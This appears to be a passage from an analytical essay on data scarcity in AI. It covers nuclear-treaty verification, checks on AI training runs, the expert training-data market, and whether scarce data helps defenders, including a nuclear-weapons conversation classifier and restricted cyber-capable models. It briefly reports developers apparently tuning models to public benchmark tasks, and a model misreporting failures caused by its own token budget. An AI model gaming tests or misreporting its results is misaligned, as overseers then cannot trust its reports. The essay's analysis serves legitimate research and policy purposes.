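The loss soon affected American assessments. The State Department still had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits, but it could say only that Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its existing land-based missiles without building new silos, so counting launchers from space would not reveal the increase.

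New START expired on 5 February 2026. Six days later, Russia said it would keep to its limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), but neither side has to let the other check. The duty not to interfere with each other's satellites also ended with the treaty.

A 1988 agreement requires notice of long-range missile launches, and a 1989 agreement requires notice of major exercises. Neither depends on New START. The State Department (2023) said the United States was still complying with both, and launch notices were continuing in both directions in November 2025, according to *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025). In November 2026, the United States, Russia and China agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, but the Arms Control Association notes that their statement contained no steps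 towards new limits.

The United States and Russia have little inspection data to train a model on. They made only 328 inspections under New START, and most of the detailed records remain secret. An AI model could still look for inconsistencies in old declarations, but it can't use them to determine how many warheads Russia has loaded since the declarations stopped.

### Satellite images and who can withhold them

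Governments and independent researchers can now buy the kind of satellite images that only a few intelligence services could obtain during the Cold War. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) describes how researchers outside government found 320 new missile silos in China in 2021.

In the best ordinary commercial satellite images, each pixel covers about 30 centimetres of ground. B-52 bombers that can carry nuclear weapons have a fin on each side, about 30 centimetres long, that other B-52s lack. The fin would fill roughly one pixel in a commercial image, too little for any model to identify reliably. Intelligence satellites take sharper images. A classified American photograph that Donald Trump posted in 2019 had a resolution of 10 centimetres or finer.

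Access to commercial images can also end suddenly. In 2001, the US government bought exclusive rights to one company's satellite images of Afghanistan. In March 2025, it temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to a government programme that supplied images from the American company Maxar. If a treaty's members relied on American companies, the US government could decide what the other members were able to check. Those members could reduce this risk by buying from companies in several countries or launching their own satellites.

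### One violation in 10,000 site-days

Because violations are rare, even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose inspectors monitor 27 sites for a year, or about 10,000 site-days, and a violation occurs at one site on one day. Their detector flags 99% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary days. It will probably catch the violation, but it will also produce about 100 false alarms, so an alarm has only about a 1% chance of being real.

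A better model would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% to reduce the 100 false alarms to one. A second sensor that measures something different can achieve this with the same error rates as the first. It would clear about 99 of the false alarms and confirm the real alarm 99% of the time, leaving inspectors with about two alarms to investigate. This works only if the two sensors' errors are independent. If both are cameras, a good decoy may fool both.

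The second source can be a sensor or the other side's advance notice of maintenance work, which lets inspectors explain many alarms without visiting the site. A country could disguise cheating as maintenance, but Morić and Korda point out that an unusual amount of maintenance would look suspicious.

An on-site visit gives the strongest evidence because inspectors can enter a building that a satellite sees only from above. But at New START's limit of 18 visits a year, following up 101 alarms would take more than five years, while following up two would take a few weeks. Sensors and visits are therefore more useful together. Without visits, a government has to decide whether to accuse a nuclear power of cheating based on an alarm that may well be false.

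Inspectors may not know their detector's sensitivity, the share of violations it catches. They can measure its false-alarm rate from thousands of ordinary days, but measuring sensitivity requires known violations, which are rare.

### Simulations, earthquakes and open silo doors

Developers can simulate some of the missing examples. Seismic waves follow known physics, so a program can calculate the signal a nuclear test would produce at a particular station and add real background noise. American scientists have set off chemical explosions at the old nuclear test site in Nevada to improve these calculations. A model can also learn from natural earthquakes how waves travel through the rock between a suspected test site and each station, even though the source is different.

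Simulation is less useful when the other side is trying to hide something. A developer can insert a missile launcher into thousands of satellite images, but has to guess how another country would disguise it. The model then learns to find launchers hidden in the ways the developer thought of. A government could train the model on data from its own bases, where it knows what every silo contains, though another country's missiles and routines will differ.

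Morić and Korda want countries to create better data for one another through what they call "cooperative technical means". The inspecting side would choose a silo and a time, and the host would open the silo door while a satellite passed overhead. The host would also remove the missile's nose cover to expose the cones that hold the warheads, so that the other side could count them. AI would count bombers in radar images, which can be taken at night and through cloud, and then direct a sharper camera to read codes painted on the aircraft.

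Some of their suggestions are simple. A host could lay metal chains or compacted sand across the roads to a warhead store. If a truck drove over them, a radar satellite could detect the disturbance on its next pass, even if it had not imaged the truck. The host could also block the store's doors with concrete, so that anyone removing a warhead would need heavy machinery that is easy to see from space. Such measures may improve detection more than a better image model would, because they make the model's task much easier.

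The proposal has clear limits, most of which it acknowledges. A satellite can count the cones on a missile but can't tell a warhead from a decoy, so its count is only an upper limit on the number of warheads. Loading one large Russian missile takes about 12 hours, so a country could do it unseen if satellite passes were further apart than that. Small-scale cheating would remain possible, as it was under New START. A base then had an hour after an inspection was announced before it had to lock down, which was often long enough for Russia to drive its mobile launchers away.

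The scheme still requires a government's permission, but for something easier to grant than a visit, which may make it more realistic while relations are bad. If a government stopped opening its silos, the other side would be left with ordinary satellite images, though Morić and Korda consider a refusal to cooperate a better sign of cheating than anything inspectors usually find. Glaser and Niemeyer (2021) make the more modest case that satellites, environmental sampling and other remote monitoring could complement on-site inspections and make them less intrusive.

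### Confirming a warhead without seeing its design

New START's inspectors could use radiation detectors to confirm that an object was not nuclear, but they never had to prove that a warhead was real. A treaty on dismantling warheads would require that proof, because a country could otherwise destroy fakes and keep the real ones. Detailed radiation measurements could identify a warhead, but they would also reveal design secrets.

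An *information barrier* is a sealed device that sits between the detector and the inspector. It might check whether an object contains more than an agreed amount of weapons-grade plutonium, then show a green light for yes or a red one for no. The host has to trust that the device doesn't record the measurements, and the inspector has to trust that it has no hidden switch that turns the light green. Each side wants to examine the electronics in private, but neither wants the other to handle them last.

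In 2014, the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a method that avoids this problem by never measuring the secret in the first place. It borrows from *zero-knowledge proofs*, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The inspector first needs one warhead that is almost certainly real, such as one chosen at random from a deployed missile. The method then tests whether a second object is identical to it:

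1. A beam of neutrons passes through each object to a grid of detectors. The number reaching each detector depends on the design, so the raw counts are secret.
2. Before the test, the host secretly loads each detector with a starting count. If 700 neutrons should get through a real warhead at one point, the host loads 300 there, to make a total of 1,000.
3. A real warhead gives about 1,000 everywhere, which tells the inspector nothing about its design.
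4. If a fake lets 800 neutrons through at that point, the total is 1,100. Random variation is typically about 32, so the difference stands out.

The host could cheat by choosing starting counts that suit the fake. To prevent this, the host prepares two supposedly identical grids, and the inspector decides which one to use with which object. A host who had prepared one grid for the fake would have a 1 in 2 chance of avoiding detection in one round, and a 1 in 32 chance over five. Researchers demonstrated the method in 2016 on arrangements of metal cubes, but using it on real warheads would require two governments to agree on every detail.

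These checks allow verification despite secrecy, but they produce hardly any data for training AI because each one yields only a yes or a no. AI could help engineers search an information barrier's software for hidden switches or test a protocol for leaks, but the host would still have to decide to put a warhead in front of the detector.

### Inspecting AI development

Governments could face similar problems verifying an agreement to limit AI development, such as a ban on training runs above a certain size. Satellite images can reveal large data centres by their buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, but not whether the computers inside are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. To find out, inspectors would need records of how many chips a company has and how it has used them.

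Counting chips gives an upper limit on how much training a developer can do in a given time, much as counting launchers gives an upper limit on how many warheads a country can use. If a treaty banned training runs of more than 10^26 calculations, and each chip managed 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, a company with 10,000 chips would need about 290 days to reach the treaty's limit, while one with 100,000 would need 29. That limit would become less reliable over time, since better training methods let developers get the same capability from fewer calculations.

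Activity records could show what the chips did. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. The company would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors could repeat small parts of it to check that the fingerprints match. They wouldn't have to examine every chip, because if a banned run used 1% of the chips, checking 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that was used in the run. Sampling could be far more powerful here than under New START, whose inspectors could check only ten missiles or bombers a year.

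Data for training detectors would also be much easier to get for a treaty limiting AI training runs than for the nuclear test ban. Setting off a nuclear weapon to test a seismic model would break the ban, but a company could stage a thousand small training runs, disguise them in different ways and record the power use and network traffic of each. Inspectors would then know how often their detector catches violations, at least for the disguises the company had tried. The largest runs would be too expensive to stage often, so inspectors would have to assume that they leave traces similar to those of the small runs.

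Getting permission would be the greater obstacle. Companies treat their models, training data and methods as trade secrets, and governments may run military work in the same buildings. A sealed computer like the one that could compare two countries' negotiating terms might also help by reporting only whether a run had broken the limit. Both sides would have to trust the chips that produced the records, which is difficult when a company in one country designed the chips and a factory in another made them.

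Random checks also work only if the list of chips is complete. Chip makers' sales records would be a good start because only a few companies make the most advanced chips, but smuggling and resale would leave gaps in them. A data centre full of unregistered chips would never come up in the sample. Inspectors would have to find it from outside, then persuade its government to let them in.

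## Can paid experts supply the missing data?

An AI company that can't get a bank's deal files, a ministry's cables or an inspector's logs can still hire people who used to work with such records. Former bankers can invent a merger, do the work it would require and explain how they would grade that work. An industry now sells this kind of data to AI developers, and buying it is the most direct way to use money to make up for scarce data.

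### From a banker to a training task

Collecting data from experts starts with recruiting them. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), its test of professional work in 44 occupations, OpenAI required experts to have at least four years of experience and to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. The experts averaged 14 years of experience. Mercor is a San Francisco company that supplies experts to AI developers. According to Contrary Research, which writes reports on private companies, every Mercor candidate has a 20-minute video interview with an AI voice agent.

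*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mercor worked with 256 experts to build a test of investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Teams spent five to ten days on an invented project, taking roles such as partner or analyst, with one person playing the customer. They wrote emails, did research and made spreadsheets and slides. Each project produced a *practice environment*, a simulated workplace in which a model can try real work. Each of the 33 environments contains nine applications and an average of 166 files.

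Experts then wrote tasks that a model could complete only by using those files. One banking task is to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio from the share price in a valuation model and the earnings in a separate document. For each task, the experts wrote a reference answer and a *rubric*, a list of statements that a grader can judge true or false. They tested drafts on leading models so they could make the tasks harder.

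Other experts then did 96 of the 480 tasks from scratch, and a tenth of those 96 had a minor fault. The tasks took them 1.37 hours on average, compared with an estimate of 1.70 hours.

A developer can use the same materials for training. The model attempts a task, a second model marks the result against the rubric, and the developer adjusts the first model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Software can do most of the marking. In APEX-Agents, the marking model agreed with human experts on 98.5% of the statements.

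A rubric can include only what its author can put into words. GDPval partly avoids this by showing experts two or more unlabelled pieces of work and asking which is best, so they can prefer one without fully knowing why. But each comparison took over an hour, and experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

### What the market pays

Mercor's annualized revenue grew from $34.6 million at the end of 2024 to $760 million a year later and $2 billion in June 2026, according to Sacra, which researches private companies. In November, Mercor's chief executive announced a $20 billion valuation (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*).

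These figures include the money Mercor passes on to experts. *The AI "Data Factory" Behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a Chinese article on documents obtained by The Information, reports that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of AI models. It also reports that Mercor pays contractors roughly two-thirds of its revenue, which would be about $410 million for those six months. In late 2025, Mercor said its experts earned more than $85 an hour on average. At $85, $410 million buys 4.8 million hours, or the work of about 4,800 people full-time for six months. Foody says Mercor's network has more than five million experts. Split equally, the money would come to about $80 each, so most of them must be doing very little work for Mercor.

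Mercor has large competitors. Surge AI reportedly had more than $1 billion in revenue in 2024, and Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI in 2025. Turing, which began by supplying programmers, reached annualized revenue of about $300 million in 2024. AI developers don't publish their total spending on expert data, but the suppliers' revenues suggest several billion dollars a year. The Information reported in 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending over $1 billion within a year on practice environments alone.

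### Banking scores doubled in 2026

Banking is a good example because something is known about both the data and the results. In October 2025, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to build financial models and write prompts to go with them.

In the first APEX-Agents results, published by Vidgen and colleagues in January 2026, GPT-5 and the newer GPT-5.2 tied for the best banking score, each meeting every statement in the rubric in 27.3% of attempts. On consulting tasks, the newer model had improved from 12.3% to 22.7%. So GPT-5.2 was a better model overall but no better at banking, though it came out less than two months after the Bloomberg report, perhaps too soon for the bankers' work to have an effect.

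Scores then rose quickly. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 55.7% in banking and GPT-6 Astra at 67.3% in consulting. Mercor's *APEX newsletter* ranks Google's Gemini 4 Argon first across all three professions, with 82.4%. Mercor revised the test in September, so some of the rise since January may come from changes to the tasks.

### Did the bankers cause it?

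The best banking score doubled during a year in which models also got much better at mathematics and programming. Either general capability or practice in other simulated offices could explain much of the gain. Measuring how much the bankers' tasks contributed would require comparing the same model trained with and without them, and developers rarely publish such comparisons for their leading models.

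Smaller experiments provide better causal evidence. In 2022, OpenAI used demonstrations and rankings from about 40 contractors to train versions of GPT-3 to follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The contractors' data clearly caused that improvement, but the model learned to be helpful rather than to practice a profession.

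Surge AI ran a more direct test in early 2026. It built a simulated customer-support department with rubrics written by experts, and trained an open-weight model, GLM 4.6, in it. The model's success rate on tasks it hadn't seen rose from about 25% to 37%, and it improved by a few points on other companies' tests of similar skills. Surge AI sells such environments, so it had a reason to publish a success. But it compared the same model before and after training, so the gain can't be explained by a switch to a newer, more capable model.

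GDPval gives a reason to be careful about scores on public tests. In 2025, experts judged the best model's work to be at least as good as a professional's 47.6% of the time. Mercor has since scored newer models on GDPval's public tasks and on an extended version with tasks that developers haven't seen:

| Model | Public tasks | Extended version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
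| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Harder new tasks could lower every score, but they don't easily explain why Fable 5 went from last place to first. A likely reason is that some developers had prepared their models for tasks like the public ones, and part of the benefit didn't carry over to the new tasks. Mercor sells new tasks, so it benefits if old ones look unreliable, but the change in ranking is hard to dismiss.

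Models also seem to do worse on tasks set in a workplace than on professional questions. GPT-5 scored 67.0% on an earlier Mercor index covering banking, consulting, law and primary care medicine (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025, *The AI Productivity Index*). In APEX-Agents, where it had to find the material among the files, it met an average of 32.9% of the statements in each rubric. The tasks differ, so this is only a rough comparison.

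### Epoch AI's office

Epoch AI's test of AI models on its own work raises the possibility that experts and rubrics still miss something important. In the first round in October 2026, six models tried 11 tasks, including designing graphics, researching data centres and planning experiments. Each model got about the same context as a new employee, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt without help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models met 65% of the items that Epoch AI would check in an employee's work.

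In the November round, Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's capabilities index. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The result partly reflects Epoch AI's choice of tasks. In October, Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task, which it now partly automates, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably.

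Unwritten standards are a plausible explanation. Foody divides professional knowledge into how people do a task in general and how a particular company wants it done. An outside expert can sell the first kind, but the second stays with the employer and often isn't written down. A new employee learns it from colleagues over several months, which a model with only one attempt can't do.

But the failures reported by Hong and colleagues only partly fit this explanation. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's graphics, which showed the standard it had to meet, and still produced a cluttered one. GPT-6 Astra gave the models in its pilot experiment such small token budgets that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Any researcher should know to check whether the budget caused the failures. By the two-way test for a bottleneck,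 this looks more like poor judgement than missing data.

When Mercor (2026) revised APEX-Agents, it found that a model might search the office messages for a missing figure in one attempt but not in the next. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent of the top models, but it passed all four attempts on only 56.3% of tasks. Older results from Scale AI also point to both causes. In its 2025 test of freelance projects, 45.6% of agents' failed submissions were below the quality a client would accept. It also found that 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, such as videos that stopped early, and avoiding those faults doesn't require knowing a client's taste.

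Epoch AI could tell the two explanations apart by giving the models its checklist before they start. If their scores rose sharply, the main obstacle was unwritten standards, which an employer could write down in an afternoon. If their scores barely changed, the models would need better judgement, which experts might help to teach by marking many attempts.

### What $7.5 million buys

If a developer hired 500 experts for 100 hours each at $150 an hour, the rate Bloomberg reported for the bankers, their pay would total $7.5 million for 50,000 hours of work. A supplier that pays experts two-thirds of its revenue would charge the developer about $11.3 million.

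Those hours would produce about 3,300 tasks if each task took ten hours to write and solve and five reviewers each spent an hour on it. GDPval has 1,320 tasks, which received an average of five human reviews each. A model can attempt every task hundreds of times and another model can mark the attempts, so the developer pays the experts only once.

A large training run costs far more than the expert data. Using 100,000 chips for 100 days at an assumed $2 per chip-hour would cost $480 million, so the data would add a little over 2%. A leading developer could buy similar datasets for ten professions for less than a quarter of the cost of the chips. A foundation or a foreign ministry could afford a single dataset.

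Higher pay also attracts more experts, but only if there are more to hire. At $300 an hour, the same dataset would still cost a small fraction of the training run. However, the IAEA employs only around 300 inspectors at a time, so hiring 500 former inspectors would mean persuading a sizeable share of everyone who has recently done the job.

### Could a former diplomat take the job?

People who have worked in government can do this work, but what they put into the tasks can raise legal problems. GDPval's experts included people who had worked for the US Department of Defense, the Department of Justice and the Air Force.

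American officials with security clearances sign a lifelong agreement not to disclose classified information, and breaking it can be a crime. People with access to the most sensitive intelligence also agree to submit for government review anything they write that draws on it, expressly including fiction. An invented crisis for a model to practise on could therefore need approval if its author based it on real intelligence. An author who skips a required review can lose the fee. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's profits from a book he had published without review, even though the government didn't argue in the case that the book revealed secrets.

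For a year after leaving the US government, anyone who took part in a treaty or trade negotiation is also barred from using confidential information from it to advise others about the talks while they continue. IAEA inspectors remain bound by the agency's confidentiality rules after they leave.

A retired American diplomat could still lawfully teach a model many skills, such as drafting compromise wording or preparing a minister for a meeting, and an inspector could write practice cases about an imaginary nuclear plant. Bankers also have to keep former clients' secrets, and 22 of the 33 APEX-Agents environments use entirely fictional organisations. Fictional material works well for teaching a model a method but poorly for teaching it facts.

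An ordinary data supplier would struggle to enforce these limits. Its reviewers usually lack clearances, so they might not recognise a secret, and letting them read one would already be a breach. Suppliers are also targets for theft. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor lost Meta's business because of a 2026 security breach. A government could avoid both problems by hiring its own former officials to write tasks on a classified network, but then it would control the data.

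### Expertise that nobody has to sell

Some knowledge can't be bought even though it isn't secret. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded physical work and tasks involving extensive tacit knowledge from GDPval. Recordings and rankings can capture some judgement that experts can't explain, but they don't give a model a laboratory worker's manual skill.

Expert judgment is harder to trust on rare events. In 2009, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued that people develop trustworthy intuition only where events follow regular patterns and people get good feedback on their decisions. Bankers can develop it because they build financial models every week and soon hear about their mistakes, but no living diplomat has settled a dozen wars between nuclear powers. If a developer paid 500 diplomats to grade proposals for such a settlement, their grades might agree closely, but the agreement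 could reflect shared training rather than knowledge of what works. By contrast, paying ordinary volunteers worked well for the Habermas Machine because they could report directly whether they liked a statement.

Facts about current politics also go out of date. If a third of the officials in a foreign government change jobs each year, only about 44% of the people a retired diplomat knew will still be in the same posts after two years. The diplomat's understanding of how ministries work lasts much longer. A developer should therefore pay experts for lasting skills and supply current facts in the model's context.

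### Which professions come first

Profit strongly influences which expertise developers buy. For GDPval, OpenAI chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each of the largest sectors of the American economy. The test includes government work, but from jobs such as compliance officer and social worker. Kan and colleagues excluded government from GDPx altogether.

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 benchmarks to the US government's list of 923 occupations. Only 208 occupations had a task covered by at least five benchmark questions, and those with larger total wages were more likely to be covered. The benchmarks covered many of the tasks that lawyers do but hardly any that court clerks do, although the clerks' work is about as suitable for AI. Mercor chose the 29 benchmarks, and the map doesn't cover private training data. But developers tend to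 buy data for the skills they measure, so training data probably has the same bias.

This affects the order in which AI gains skills. Treaty inspection and mediation between states employ very few people, so their total wages are tiny however much a successful treaty is worth. Mercor probably won't build datasets for these skills unprompted, though it is looking for new customers. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that those customers may include Chinese AI developers. A public funder could commission the lawful part of a mediation dataset from the same suppliers for about the price in the example, then give it to every developer. If training on it costs little and improves their models, most developers have no obvious reason to refuse it.

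## Do the scarce inputs favour states and defenders?

Governments own many of the most sensitive archives and can refuse to sell them at any price. If states and people protecting their own systems hold most of the inputs that AI can't replace, scarcity might make the world safer without anyone planning it. Criminals and terrorists would have the same general-purpose models as everyone else, but the people guarding against them would also have these inputs.

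States own many of the scarce inputs. The American national laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons, hold decades of archived data and can run simulations that nobody outside can match, as CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* points out. Governments also run spy satellites, seismic networks and laboratories for the most dangerous pathogens. Defenders have the different advantage of knowing their own systems. A bank has its source code, a map of its network and years of logs showing normal activity, whereas an intruder has to work all of this out.

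### Attacking states and private defenders

A state can be the attacker, and most defenders are companies, hospitals or individuals:

| | Attacking | Defending |
|---|---|---|
| State | Has weapons data, secret software flaws and specialist staff | Has sensors and intelligence, but often doesn't own the systems it has to protect |
| Non-state group | Has public data, anything it can steal and cheap practice on copied software | Has its own code, logs and records, but little intelligence about who might attack |

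Scarce inputs help states in both columns. Whether they also help defence depends on what the data describe. Data about a weapon can help their holder build it as well as recognise it, whereas data about one hospital's network mostly help that hospital, unless an attacker steals them.

A state can also lose its advantage if its tools are stolen. For years, the US National Security Agency (NSA) used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for spying without telling Microsoft. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool for exploiting it. A month later, hackers whom the American and British governments linked to North Korea used the flaw in an attack called WannaCry, which disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. Microsoft had issued a fix in March, but many organisations hadn't installed it. They would have had years to do so if the NSA had reported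 the flaw when it found it.

Russia and China, the rivals that could do the United States the most damage, have their own weapons laboratories, satellites and pathogen collections, so they don't need to steal American data. American archives therefore give the United States less advantage over them than over weaker opponents.

### Secret expertise in a nuclear classifier

The state's advantage is clearest in nuclear weapons, and one project has already used it for defence. In April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for American warheads, began testing whether Anthropic's Claude models would reveal dangerous information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

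After a year of tests, the NNSA listed signs that a conversation might be about building a weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that it could share with Anthropic, which turned it into a classifier that labels conversations as concerning or harmless. The NNSA couldn't show Anthropic its secrets, and Anthropic didn't want to show the NNSA its users' conversations, so they checked the classifier on invented prompts. They used more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

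The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, with an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that almost three quarters of the prompts were concerning, so only about 80 were harmless if there were 300 in total. With no false alarms in 80 prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 4%, which is far too high for treaty verification, where real cases are rare. When Anthropic ran the classifier on real traffic, it flagged some harmless conversations about news from the Middle East. A second system that reviewed flagged conversations together correctly classified them as harmless.

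The NNSA was able to share the protective part of its knowledge without the rest, because a company needs a weapons expert to tell it which questions are worrying but doesn't need the answers. Anthropic has offered the approach to other developers, but it does little for open-weight models, whose users can leave the classifier out.

The gain in safety is probably modest. A terrorist group would still need enriched uranium or plutonium, which no model can provide, and a government with its own weapons scientists doesn't need Claude's help.

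### Public genomes and private measurements

States have a smaller lead in biology, because an attacker and a vaccine designer can download many of the same viral genomes. Governments do keep some information secret, such as intelligence about foreign weapons programmes and their own defensive research results. This information can help officials decide which vaccines to stockpile. But vaccine companies and most of the hospitals that would see the first patients are outside government and may never receive it.

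Restricted knowledge also hasn't always stayed with defenders. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, though a National Academies review found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't prove where the anthrax came from.

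Keeping measurements private may also protect less than it used to. Anthropic tested its Mythos 5 model on unpublished results from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, asking it to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Anthropic hadn't specifically trained the model for this, yet it beat specialised protein models by reasoning alone. Shell assembly was the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, so the result doesn't show that a model could predict virulence. But a stronger general model did well without the missing data, which is consistent with the data being replaceable.

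An attacker needs only one successful release and can choose the pathogen, while defenders have to prepare for many. Once an outbreak begins, defenders gain samples, patients and public laboratories to learn from, but they lack time. The US government wants AI to help detect outbreaks, identify their sources and develop countermeasures faster, according to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, a list of national research challenges.

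### Source code against cheap practice

In cybersecurity, attackers get feedback almost as easily as mathematicians do. They can install a copy of a program on their own computer, attack it thousands of times and see at once whether it breaks, without the program's owner finding out. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, works in much the same way, identifying where a program might fail, testing each possibility and returning a working attack. Anthropic didn't train it to do this. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) attributes the skill to better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. The model therefore gained a dangerous skill through general capability, without needing a scarce dataset.

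Defenders can use the same method, and access to their private source code may help them find flaws that are hard to find from outside. How much this helps depends on how thoroughly each side searches. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe studied this in 2019 by asking how the *offence-defence balance*, which compares what attackers and defenders have to invest to win, changes as both invest more. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) builds on their work.

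In a simplified version of their model, a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds each flaw with probability p. On average, the attacker finds 100 × p × (1 − p) flaws that the defender misses. That is 9 flaws when p is 10%, 25 when it is 50%, 9 again at 90% and about 1 at 99%. Better search tools therefore help attackers at first and defenders later. If access to source code raises the defender's chance to 90% while the attacker's stays at 50%, the attacker has 5 usable flaws instead of 25, though one may be enough for an attack.

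Logs help defenders after an attacker has got in. *International AI Safety Report 2025* points out that the attacker usually still has to take several steps, each of which gives the defender a chance to notice. If an attack takes ten steps and the logs have a 10% chance of revealing each one, the attacker goes unnoticed 35% of the time. If better analysis of the logs raises the chance for each step to 30%, that falls to less than 3%. Attackers also can't practise against a company's monitoring on their own computers, as they can with a copied program.

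However, a criminal who doesn't care which company to rob can try 100 of them. If each attempt has just under a 3% chance of success, the criminal has about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Keeping logs private therefore protects one particular target, such as a weapons laboratory, better than it protects everyone.

Neither attackers nor defenders have a clear lead in direct contests between AI systems. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), AI agents attacked and defended computers in live competitions. When defenders also had to keep the computers' services running to succeed, the success rates of attack and defence did not differ significantly. The researchers conclude that an advantage for attackers "is not an inevitability". But competition machines are new to both sides, so the contests leave out the defender's main advantage, years of experience with its own system.

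### Giving defenders the model first

A lack of data doesn't hold back attackers here, so developers restrict access to the model itself. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, calls this *differential access*. Its *Asymmetry by Design* proposes that developers promote access to low-risk capabilities, manage access to riskier ones and deny access by default to the most dangerous. Defenders would get priority at every level, so that they can prepare before attackers have similar tools.

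Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the largest test so far. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 12 launch partners, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, to find flaws in their own and open-source software. In June, it released its next model in two forms, Claude Mythos 5 for approved defenders and Claude Fable 5 for everyone. Fable is the same model with classifiers that pass requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic has kept this division, and organisations can now apply for Mythos through verification programmes for cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

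Mosk compared 13 large American firms, which had early access, with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and took no longer to fix them. The share of their disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from a baseline of 1.4%.

The exploited share fell because the firms disclosed more flaws, while the number exploited stayed the same. Suppose attackers exploit 14 of 1,000 disclosed flaws, or 1.4%. If the firms then disclose 2,500 and attackers still exploit 14, the share drops to 0.56% although there are no fewer attacks. The study is good evidence that publishing many more flaws didn't give attackers more to use, contrary to what critics of disclosure might have expected. It is weaker evidence that attacks became rarer. The study is also limited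 because Anthropic chose the firms, and Mosk could see when they issued fixes but not when their customers installed them.

Huawei and Lenovo had the source code of their own products and could use Chinese AI models. The American firms also had their own code, but they could search it with Mythos. Chinese firms' disclosures did not increase nearly as much as those of the American firms. Since both sides had private code, the difference seems to come from the stronger model rather than from access to data.

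Many other defenders lack the capacity to act on reported flaws. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that the important limit is how fast organisations can check these flaws and deliver fixes. A town hospital with one IT specialist won't benefit much from a list of 500 flaws, and won't know which of them a foreign intelligence service is about to use. The government might, but IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* notes that developers design their access programmes without a full view of the threats. The developer's model, the hospital's logs and the government's knowledge of threats are each much less useful without the others.

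Lawfare similarly criticises both Anthropic's narrow programme and OpenAI's broader one for lacking a concrete plan for the organisations that most need help. The security executive Jaya Baloo goes further in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, arguing that restricting models can widen the gap between rich organisations and the rest.

Since August, Anthropic has reached more defenders without giving them the model, by letting business customers have Mythos 5 scan code they own. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes, but can't ask the model to write an attack (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Who can use the skill, and on which software, then depends on who owns the code. Ownership gives defenders less of an advantage with open-source programs, because attackers can read the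 code too. The defenders' main advantage there is a head start, which ends when attackers get a comparable model.

### Federal data and the Genesis Mission

The US government is now trying to combine its scarce data with companies' models. In November 2025, President Trump ordered the Energy Department to build a shared AI platform for science, which would train models on federal scientific datasets. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) calls these the world's largest such collection. A year later, the programme had 297 research projects at 369 institutions, and companies had promised $2.5 billion worth of AI tools and computing, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026).

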